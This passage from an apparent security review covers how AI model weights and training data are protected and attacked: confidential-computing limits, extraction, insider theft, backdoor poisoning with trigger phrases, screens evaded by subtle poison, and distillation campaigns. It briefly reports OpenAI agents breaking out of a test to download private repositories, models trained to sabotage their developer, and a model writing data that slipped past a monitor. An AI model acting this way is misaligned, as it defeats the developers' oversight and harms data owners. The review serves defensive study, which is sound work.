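Yin and Wang (2026) point out in *The Serialized Bridge* that Nvidia's accelerators protect their own memory with access controls but do not encrypt it. Someone who got past those controls, or read the memory chips directly, would get the unencrypted weights.

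Attestation also has limits. As Asad and colleagues explain, a fingerprint identifies software without showing that it is safe, so a chip will attest to a program even if it contains a backdoor. According to Yin and Wang, customers also cannot yet verify the software that manages the network between accelerators working together. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis of Nvidia's system, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

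### What the protection costs in speed

Three studies from 2026 compared Nvidia accelerators with the protection switched on and off. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested one H100, from the older Hopper generation. Yin and Wang tested the newer B300. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested up to eight B200s, from the same generation as the B300.

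| Study | Accelerator | Output lost when serving a model | What changed the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | 15–17% | The larger of two models lost more |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | 13–27% | One changed setting recovered 57% of the loss in one test |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | 1–3% when tuned, 30–40% with some standard set-ups | Software settings and the type of request |

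Wang and colleagues report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for the H100, but they divide the difference by the slower speed. Dividing by the normal speed, as a customer would probably expect, gives 15% and 17%, which can be compared with the other figures.

The range is wide because the slowdown depends on how often software moves data between the main processor and the accelerator. Yin and Wang found that the B300 did its calculations at 99.8% of normal speed, but every transfer has to go through an encrypted channel, which adds a fixed set-up delay. Software that makes many small transfers slows down sharply, though engineers can rewrite it to make fewer. One model took 287 seconds to load with the default method and 8.4 seconds with a loader designed for the protected mode. The slowdown in training is harder to reduce because the accelerators constantly exchange data. Asad and Grunseid measured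 a performance loss of 10–13% on eight accelerators.

The lowest figures come from Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, a company that benefits from low figures. Yin and Wang work for Phala, another confidential computing company, and most of their results are single runs. Still, the three studies together make it hard to argue that confidential computing is too slow to use. A developer who switches it on without tuning the software should expect a performance loss of 15–25%, and perhaps more on the newest chips.

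### Physical attacks and the vendors' replies

The speed tests don't measure whether the protection works. In 2025 several research groups attacked it by placing a device between a server's processor and its memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Current server processors encrypt the same data at the same memory address the same way every time, so someone watching the encrypted traffic can learn from its patterns. The *TEE.fail* team recovered an attestation key from an Intel machine with fully up-to-date protections.

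With that key, they could sign false reports. They ran AI software with no protection and still passed the checks, including Nvidia's. The failure is serious because the owner of the weights relies on the report when deciding whether to send the decryption key. The attack requires both physical access and control of the machine's operating system. The operator of a rented server already has both, though a burglar would struggle to get them.

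Intel's reply, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats that its technology is not meant to stop such physical attacks. SecurityWeek reported that AMD took the same position. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. AMD has gone a little further than Intel and now checks memory for one kind of tampering when a machine starts, but *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an earlier attack in which a cheap device got past this kind of check.

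That paper's attack is more worrying in one respect, because it uses only software. It extracted the root secret from an older generation of AMD server chips, which lets an attacker forge reports from those chips. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) covers two more attacks that take over a computer by disturbing its graphics card's memory. The demonstration used a gaming card, and the researchers said a workstation card was also vulnerable. These attacks are a warning about accelerator memory in general, but not evidence that anyone has broken the protected mode of data-centre chips.

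Since better memory encryption needs new hardware, some researchers have turned to proving where a machine is. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that a data centre's operator sign a certificate for each processor's unique identity number. The owner of the weights checks this certificate along with the normal attestation, an extra check that added about 5 milliseconds in tests. Intel and AMD have their own ways of proving who manages a machine, but each covers only the vendor's own chips, and AMD's is meant mainly for cloud companies.

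This helps against a stranger who poses as a reputable data centre, but not if someone inside the real data centre attaches the device, a case Sakurai leaves out. The customer therefore still has to trust the operator's guards and staff, which the technology was meant to make unnecessary. Asad and colleagues describe the same problem. The design is meant to protect against software attacks by the cloud company, but that company is usually also the one trusted not to tamper with the hardware. Confidential computing is still a good extra layer against remote intruders for a developer with its own guarded buildings, but a valid report doesn't prove that the weights are safe on machines rented in premises the developer has never inspected.

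### Hiding or sealing the weights in memory

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) is designed to protect weights while they lie unencrypted in accelerator memory. Standard software stores them in long, orderly blocks, so a thief who copies the raw memory can work out which numbers belong where. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters them around the memory, while the legitimate software keeps a map of their locations. It also fills the spare capacity of the link to the accelerator with dummy traffic, which leaves less room for stolen data.

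The researchers tested CloakLM by attacking it themselves. They rebuilt 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours from an ordinary set-up, but could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time with CloakLM running. Its dummy traffic increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than 8 minutes, a delay that would only inconvenience a thief. Users would notice no delay in the answers, but a model takes roughly one second longer per gigabyte to load.

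These results are good, but the test attacker used a fairly simple method, trying different arrangements of the fragments until one gave a known correct answer. The numbers in each fragment remain readable, and a more sophisticated attacker might use them to work out the right order, much as Brown and colleagues undid their own scrambling defence. The researchers only emulated the second attack, in which a spy device listens to the link, and the model they protected from it was a simple two-way classifier. CloakLM also relies on the host computer being trustworthy, so it offers no protection against someone who controls the operating system. Jain and colleagues say that they want to make theft expensive, not impossible, and their evidence supports that more limited claim.

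A more direct solution would be the tamper-resistant weight module that RAND recommended, which would have to withstand people opening or probing it. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked developing it eighth in importance among AI security priorities and confidential computing fourth, but the rankings don't show whether anyone can build the module. The closest evidence is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that Thiergart and colleagues cite because its accelerator controls its own memory and its security does not depend on the main processor. A convincing test would give a finished module to skilled attackers to take apart, a situation that makers of commercial chips exclude.

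### Extraction through a public interface

A customer can steal some of a model's weights without breaking in, by sending carefully chosen questions through the ordinary interface and calculating the weights from the answers. In 2016 researchers recovered all the weights of a simple statistical classifier this way. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the exact final layer of a commercial language model, as Brown and colleagues note in their history of the subject.

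The final layer turns the model's internal calculations into a score for every possible next token. It is a small part of a large model, and the attack did not reveal the other layers. But it showed that a customer can sometimes learn exact weights through a commercial interface. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them. The attack depended on detailed probabilities for the next token, so a provider can make it much harder by giving out less of that information, though this makes the interface less useful to customers who rely on it.

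This result is now historical, but it shows why a provider should repeat such tests whenever it adds a feature that reveals more about the model's calculations. It does not show that anyone can extract a whole frontier model through today's interfaces. Distillation, by contrast, copies a model's behaviour without recovering its weights, and Brown and colleagues say the copy is usually much weaker than the original.

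### Insiders, stolen logins and guessed detection rates

Most of these experiments do not cover theft by people who already have access. Brown and colleagues, for example, exclude a thief who can plug a drive into the server. Two terabytes fit on a drive the size of a matchbox, and weights shrunk 16 times would fit on a phone's memory card. The 185-day calculation would not apply to an employee with the right access, who could copy the weights in an afternoon. Network caps therefore have to be combined with locked ports, searches and rules that nobody works alone, and laboratory tests of chips cannot measure how well staff follow these precautions.

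Stolen credentials cause a similar problem. Attestation identifies a machine and its software, but an intruder with an engineer's login may be able to approve software that leaks the weights. The chip would then report that approved software was running. Brown and colleagues begin their scenario after the break-in, so their results can help a developer estimate how much time it has to catch an intruder, but not how often intruders get in.

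Apart from the simple classifier, the main theft experiments used models with 1.5 billion to 30 billion parameters, while the calculations concern models with a trillion or more. Brown and colleagues also shrank a 70-billion-parameter model but did not fully test how well it still worked. Larger models may be easier to shrink, which would help a thief, but they also run across many machines, which may make it harder to collect all the pieces. The experiments on small models can't show which effect is stronger.

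The weakest number in the arithmetic is the daily chance of detection. Brown and colleagues set it at 0.1%, call it highly dependent on the situation, and keep it fixed however fast the thief copies. The thief's chance of staying unseen changes enormously with this one assumption:

| Daily chance of detection | 185 days (full size) | 12 days (16 times smaller) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 83% | 99% |
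| 1% | 16% | 89% |
| 5% | Under 0.01% | 55% |

A developer could measure how many days a theft would go unnoticed by hiring a team to smuggle a dummy file, the same size as the weights, past its real monitoring without warning the staff on duty. Repeating the exercise at different copying speeds would also test the formula's assumption that slow copying is no harder to detect than fast copying.

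## Experiments on poisoned training data and the protection of datasets

Encrypted chips and caps on outgoing data do not protect against harmful material in the data a developer brings in. The SL5 drafters doubted that any screening could reliably find attacks hidden in outside data, and several experiments since 2023 are relevant to that doubt. In most of them, researchers plant bad examples in a dataset, train a model on it and count how often the model misbehaves.

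### Where poison enters and what it does

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the public web, where anyone can publish. They then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that developers often get these examples from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though researchers know less about how feasible this is.

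Many applications also look up documents while answering, which is called retrieval. The water utility's assistant might search a folder of manuals before it answers a question about chlorine. Anyone who can put a false manual in that folder can change the answer at once, without touching the model. The utility can undo the damage by deleting the file, whereas a developer who finds poison in training data may have to train the model again.

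Poison that makes a model worse at everything is fairly easy to notice, because the model's test scores fall. A backdoor leaves the scores unchanged, which Souly and colleagues count as part of a successful attack. An attacker can also aim for something between the two, such as making the model repeat false claims about one drug. This needs no trigger, so any patient who asks about the drug may receive the false claims.

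### Getting into a dataset for $60

Much of the early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could change the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider with little money could do so.

Split-view poisoning works on datasets that are lists of web addresses. LAION-400M pairs the addresses of about 400 million images with captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. By then some website owners have let their domain names lapse, so anyone can buy a name and serve a different picture from the old address. Carlini and colleagues checked ten datasets in 2022 to see how many images were on domains for sale. For $60 they could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 images. For $1,000 they could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each dataset, with generally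 larger shares of the older ones. Earlier experiments had shown that poisoning 0.01% of a dataset could be enough for an attack, but the attacker in those experiments could also rewrite the captions, which the buyer of a domain cannot.

The other method, frontrunning, exploits the way Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of the whole site for download. Articles are copied in a predictable order, so an attacker can work out to the minute when an article will be copied and edit it just beforehand. Volunteers usually remove vandalism from the live page within minutes, but the false text stays in the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimated that attackers could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way, which Souly and colleagues translate into about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical pretraining dataset.

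These prices are no longer current. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time, and they warned all ten maintainers, six of whom added integrity checks. The weakness remains because anyone who uses a list of web addresses still has to trust whoever owns those addresses on the day of the download.

### Why 250 documents may be enough

Researchers had usually described poisoning by the share of the training data an attacker controls. Souly and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether an attack's success depends on that share. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of text was 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned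 documents into each training set.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. An attack counted as successful if it raised perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, by more than 50. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

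Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, but they also tried other behaviours. They resumed training a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In the most dangerous version, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

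When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data alone, the German backdoor slowly weakened, which favours the defender. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, but they had too few cases to explain why.

### A fixed number against a fixed percentage

Suppose an attacker pays $1 to write and publish each poisoned document, and each document contains 1,680 tokens, the average in the gibberish experiment. The table compares the cost of 250 documents with the cost of controlling 0.1% of the training data, the share studied by an earlier team. The first two rows use the standard training sets for the smallest and largest models of Souly and colleagues, and the third uses a hypothetical larger set.

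| Training text | Cost of poisoning 0.1% | Cost of 250 documents | Share that 250 documents make up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | $7,100 | $250 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens | $155,000 | $250 | 0.00016% |
| 15 trillion tokens | $8.9 million | $250 | 0.0000028% |

Collecting more text makes a developer safer if attackers must poison a fixed percentage of the dataset, but not if they need only a fixed number of documents. In that case, collecting more may even make the attack easier. To get 250 documents into the dataset, an attacker must publish 2,500 if the crawler collects one page in ten, but only 250 if it collects everything.

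Meanwhile, poisoned documents become harder for the developer to find. At the same average length, 15 trillion tokens is about 8.9 billion documents. Reviewers who read a million of them at random would have less than a 3% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned documents. A filter that removes 99% of poisoned documents would raise the attacker's cost to $25,000, which a criminal group could easily afford. An attacker who learns how the filter works might spend less.

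The third row depends on the pattern holding well beyond the 260 billion tokens used in the largest of these experiments, and it applies only to backdoors. A made-up trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else in the training text, so few other examples compete with the poisoned ones. False claims about a real disease compete with a large amount of correct text.

### False medical claims

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and Alyakin (2025) put false medical information into The Pile, a popular public collection of training text, and trained models on it. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens was enough to make the models more likely to repeat medical errors. The poisoned models still did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks.

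If the attack depends on the percentage of false articles rather than their number, an attacker would need about 1,500 documents of the same length to poison 260 billion tokens and about 89,000 to poison 15 trillion. Both figures are much higher than 250, but a well-funded group could still manage either. To test this, researchers would have to hold the number of false articles fixed while increasing the amount of correct text, as Souly and colleagues did with triggers.

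Some subjects are probably easier to target than others. Alber and colleagues counted medical terms in The Pile and found that the names of specific medicines were among the rarest, while terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most common. There would be less correct text to counter false claims about an obscure medicine. Most of the medical terms occurred in research papers and abstracts from PubMed, where it is much harder to plant false claims than on an ordinary website.

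Attackers can also poison fine-tuning data. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, published in October 2025, models fine-tuned on poisoned data again scored about the same on standard medical benchmarks. In an earlier version of that research, *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine*, models gave more harmful advice as the share of poisoned examples rose. This is consistent with the fixed-number result, since a larger share of the same dataset also means more poisoned examples. The benchmark result matters more to a hospital choosing a model, because a good score is no evidence that the training data is free of poisoned examples.

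Alber and colleagues suggest checking a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. According to AMPLYFI's *Data Poisoning* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the study, the check caught more than 90% of harmful output. The check works however the error got into the model, but it can only catch errors about relationships the database contains.

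### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency (NSA) and five partner agencies, including the Australian Cyber Security Centre, recommend adding clean data as a defence. If the poisoned samples are few, they advise developers to "outnumber" them so that the model forgets them. Five months later, Souly and colleagues showed that even huge amounts of clean data may not help against a backdoor. In November 2026, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues showed in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can make things worse.

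The main experiment uses an effect that researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme had already described. A model can pass a trait to another model through data unrelated to the trait, as long as both started from the same base model. For example, a model that prefers owls can pass on that preference through lists of numbers.

Clarke and colleagues instructed a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael, which produced 5,000 lists containing only numbers. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then mixed in 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise.

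The extra training did not cause the German answers. Training for just as many steps on the poisoned lists alone produced none, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced them at most 4% of the time. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, German answers peaked at 59% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and fell to zero when all of them were.

Clarke and colleagues think that the clean lists resolve an ambiguity. In the poisoned data, the name Michael always appears together with the number task, so training can link German to either. It takes a smaller adjustment to link German to the task, and this has no visible effect in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. The researchers put this into a simple formula:

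L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here L is the fraction of the trait that the model shows when the trigger is present, p is the number of poisoned examples and n is the number of clean ones. The value q, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively.

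If a = 50 and c = 1,500, then 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or 76%. This is close to the measured 72%, but that is weak evidence for the formula because the researchers picked the constants for illustration. The formula also does not explain why a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

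The effect also occurs without number lists. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 examples of obsolete bird names, each addressed to Michael. The model answered Michael like someone from the nineteenth century 8% of the time. This rose to 72% when they added 20,000 examples of bird names still in use. They also trained a small image classifier on digits mislabelled as 7, with a white patch in the corner as the trigger. Adding correctly labelled digits without the patch raised its error rate on other patched digits from 10% to 61%.

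Clarke and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, a safety technique for when developers have to train on examples of bad behaviour, such as an assistant that games its grading criteria. Developers attach an explicit request for the behaviour to each example, so that the model will not show it unless asked. With this request in the prompt, the rate of misaligned answers peaked at 6.7% during training for a model trained only on such examples, and at 15.7% when 80% of the training set consisted of clean examples under a normal prompt. Under the normal prompt, the model remained about as well behaved as before training, so a tester who used only that prompt would have missed the change.

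Clean data can help in other cases. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier experiment without a trigger, in which a trait almost stopped passing between models once a quarter of the data came from an unbiased source. The harmful effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poison, and the model produced no German when general instructions replaced the clean number lists. But developers often mix similar data from several sources. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing templates or tags that identify the source, since these could act as triggers, but they have not tested this. For now, a developer who trains a test model on one supplier's data and sees nothing wrong cannot assume that the same data will be harmless in the final mixture.

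### Matching defences to attacks

NSA and its partners recommend most of the measures in the table, and the SL5 draft adds staged isolation.

| Defence | Attack it answers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of each file | Someone swaps the file after the curator listed it | Poison already present when the curator listed it |
| Digital signature | Someone replaces both the file and its hash | A signer who is dishonest or deceived |
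| Provenance record | A supplier or employee hides a change | Bad data from a correctly recorded source |
| Access control | An intruder edits the stored dataset | Poison in data collected from outside |
| Staged isolation | Unchecked outside data reaches training | Data that passes the checks |
| Filtering | Visibly harmful or unusual examples | Examples that look harmless |
| Tests of the trained model | Misbehaviour that testers can provoke | A backdoor whose trigger nobody tries |

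#### Showing that nobody changed the data

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. If a curator publishes a hash for every image, developers can reject any picture that a new domain owner has swapped. Images with harmless changes also fail the check, and Carlini and colleagues give the example of a website that has resized or cropped its images. They recommend countering frontrunning by copying Wikipedia's articles in random order, or by holding back recent edits until trusted moderators have had time to correct them.

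NSA and its partners want the original curator to sign the data and anyone who revises it to sign the revision. They also recommend an append-only provenance ledger, in which people can add entries but not quietly alter old ones. A ledger is probably most useful after an attack, because a developer who discovers one bad batch can find every model trained on it. The findings of Clarke and colleagues are a reason to also record the other data in each training run, since the same batch may be harmless in one mixture and harmful in another.

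These methods work poorly on text crawled from the open web, where no trusted original exists to compare against. For image collections, NSA and its partners suggest keeping a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites, but the filter would also remove everything that appears only once, which for text would include much of what makes a large dataset valuable. The agencies advise organisations that cannot check crawled data properly to avoid using it until better safeguards exist. A water utility can follow that advice when it fine-tunes a model, but the company that pretrained the model almost certainly couldn't. The agencies therefore tell buyers to ask the developer to certify that its training data contained no known compromised material. Such a certificate covers only what the developer has found, and it doesn't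 protect a buyer who downloads a tampered model file.

#### Screening what comes in

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires all outside data to arrive in a staging area that is physically separate from internal systems. Automated tools screen the data there, including text, images and code, and suspicious items go into quarantine. People then review either all the quarantined items or a sample large enough to show whether the tools work. This makes the checks hard to skip, but poisoned data can still get through if the checks miss it.

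*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) tested two automated screens on training sets built around false facts, using 400 examples from each set. Neither screen flagged more than 2.25% of any false-fact set, although both flagged at least 76% of openly harmful medical advice and at least 97% of risky financial advice. The screens also treated two versions of the false-fact data alike, even though one made a model misaligned and the other did not. The wording of the two versions differed, but nothing in it identified the dangerous one.

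*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) reports a similar result with stereotypes planted in apparently ordinary training text. Two screening models flagged some of the examples, mostly because of dark themes in horror fiction, but none for the stereotypes. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues had a Claude model write training data that passed a monitor similar to Anthropic's own and still made a small research model misaligned.

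Filtering is still worthwhile because it stops crude attacks and makes attackers work harder. But these screens check whether each passage looks harmful, while subtle poison depends on patterns spread across many passages that look harmless. The evidence therefore supports the doubts in the SL5 draft, at least for the kinds of screens tested.

#### Testing the finished model

Testing the trained model avoids this problem because it examines the model's behavior, which reflects any effects of mixing data. But finding the trigger is difficult. If a trigger consists of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities, and testing them all at 1,000 a second would take almost 32 years. Trying a similar but incorrect trigger may reveal little, as Souly and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models mostly behaved normally when given one. Clarke and colleagues saw a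 clearer effect with a prompt that resembled the inoculation prompt, which produced misaligned answers about 10% of the time, compared with 5% for the untrained model.

Testers do better when the model doesn't hide its behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditing agent examined five models, identified all three that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic, and cleared the two harmless ones. The researchers had not trained the three models to conceal their sabotage, so we can learn little from the result about backdoors that stay inactive until a trigger appears.

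Monitoring after release can also miss a backdoor. NSA and its partners suggest that a gradual loss of accuracy is more likely to be drift, while a sudden change points to an attack. A dormant backdoor causes neither, so an operator relying on this rule would notice nothing until somebody used the trigger, and perhaps not even then if it was used only once.

### Personal data that leaks through the model

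Training data may also need protection from the model's users. If a model has memorized a patient's record, someone who types the opening words may get the model to produce the rest. In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has the record and wants to know whether the developer trained on it. A person's presence in the dataset can itself be sensitive, for example if the dataset covers only the patients of an HIV clinic. Attackers typically look at how confidently the model predicts the record, since models tend to predict text better if they were trained on it.

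NSA and its partners recommend masking, which replaces names and other identifying details with realistic substitutes. They also say organisations should generally classify an AI system's output at the same level as its input. A hospital that applied this rule to training data would restrict a model fine-tuned on patient records in the same way as the records.

Differential privacy offers a mathematical limit on what the trained model can reveal. Take two datasets that are identical except that one contains a particular person's record. For any set S of possible training results, the method guarantees that

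P(result in S with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S without it) + δ

and that the same holds with the two datasets exchanged. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails. Suppose an attacker starts out thinking it equally likely that the dataset does or does not include the record. Ignoring δ, nothing about the model can make the attacker more than e^ε/(1 + e^ε) certain that it does. That is 52% for an ε of 0.1, 73% for an ε of 1, and 99.97% for an ε of 8. A developer who advertises differential privacy without giving ε has therefore promised very little.

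Developers usually achieve the guarantee by limiting how much each example can change the model and adding random noise during training. The noise reduces accuracy, and NSA and its partners warn that privacy techniques may also require too much computing to be practical. Accuracy is likely to fall most for rare diseases, because the noise can hide a pattern that appears in only a few records. The protection also weakens when information about one person appears in many records, unless the developer treats those records as a single unit.

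In principle, the same guarantee restricts poisoners because it limits the influence of any one document, but the limit loosens with every document they add. For 250 documents and an ε of 1, the factor e^ε becomes e^250, which is too large to restrict them in practice.

### From small models to commercial ones

Souly and colleagues pretrained models of up to 13 billion parameters, and Clarke and colleagues used language models of about 4 and 8 billion. Larger models might be easier to poison because they learn more from each example. These experiments cannot show whether 250 poisoned documents would also work on a model with a trillion parameters.

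The triggers were simple too, such as a set phrase, the name Michael or a white patch. To make the water utility's assistant overlook dangerous chlorine levels, an attacker would need it to recognise a situation and then respond plausibly over several steps. Souly and colleagues leave such attacks to future research and don't know whether more complicated behaviour requires more documents.

The largest gap is that Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the extensive fine-tuning that commercial developers use to make models helpful and to have them refuse harmful requests. They state that they have not demonstrated a complete attack, and they call the earlier evidence on whether backdoors persist inconclusive. One team found that gibberish backdoors survived two common kinds of fine-tuning, but in models of at most 7 billion parameters. Another found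 that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but had not inserted them during pretraining.

A developer could add a few hundred harmless documents with a secret trigger to a real training run and check after each stage whether the trigger still works. Without such a test, 250 documents is a reasonable estimate of the number needed to plant a simple backdoor in a freshly pretrained model of moderate size, but a finished commercial product could require many more.

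## Recorded thefts, copying campaigns and compromised model files

Recorded cases show which attacks people have carried out outside experiments, but only when someone detected and reported them. As of December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights. The known cases involve less valuable models, trade secrets and, on a far larger scale, the answers that models give to users.

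### Weights that leaked

The best-known leak is that of Meta's Llama, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Anyone Meta had approved could pass the files on without breaking into its servers, and Meta had no way to get the copies back.

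Two other cases come closer to the theft of a commercial product. In October 2022 intruders got into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures, and its image model soon appeared online. In January 2024 an unknown model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. He added that the copy was compressed and watermarked, so at least one company was already using watermarks, which researchers have since tested in the laboratory as a form of protection.

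All three leaks came to light because somebody published the weights, which a rival or a spy agency would not have done.

### Secrets taken from OpenAI and Google

Early in 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed its technology. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, the company told its staff and board that April. It did not tell the public, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and seemed to be an individual without government ties. Press reports revealed the break-in more than a year later. The hacker is believed not to have reached any training data or algorithms, but a forum post can still contain a valuable insight, and outsiders cannot check what these posts contained.

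The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, has produced a much fuller record. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* summarises the trial evidence. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. The department does not mention any model weights. During the same period, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

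Google took about 19 months to discover Ding's first upload. According to the 2024 indictment, Ding had pasted text from internal files into the notes program on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. Google noticed a later upload in December 2023, questioned him and accepted his signed statement that he had deleted the material. It searched his records and found the earlier uploads only after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a chief executive. A couple of thousand pages contain far less data than a frontier model, so we can't infer that Google would also miss a transfer of weights. But the case suggests that the daily chance of catching a patient insider can be very low, even at a company with excellent security staff.

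In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The espionage charges required proof that he knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions, but the theft convictions stood. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports that Ding was sentenced to one year minus a day and must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution.

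The other 2026 cases also involve code and credentials. Anthropic accidentally exposed nearly 2,000 source code files for about three hours, according to Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*. OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

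### Copying a model through its answers

There is far more evidence of unauthorised distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's answer) with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

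The numbers then grew. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives counts for five of them. The averages below assume that the activity lasted the whole of each period.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
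| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies mostly went through resellers known as transfer stations. These services open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards or access keys, then sell access to them. Some also record and sell their customers' conversations. SenseTime bought such transcripts, according to Anthropic, and MiniMax set up its own reseller behind a shell company.

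The most valuable material is the reasoning trace, the working a model writes before it answers, because a student model can learn a method from it as well as a result. Anthropic therefore withholds Claude's raw traces. It instead sends the customer's software a coded reference, which the software returns with its next request so that Claude can continue its earlier reasoning. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn the references back into text. In *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, Townsend (2026) reported that researchers at the company Xint had found a related flaw that let them move reasoning traces from one OpenAI model to another, which could make distillation cheaper.

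Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their users' requests to Claude without telling them and presented the replies as their own models' output. The requests included live passwords for a Russian government database. A business that sends data to a hosted AI service therefore cannot be sure which company's model will process it.

#### The September advisory

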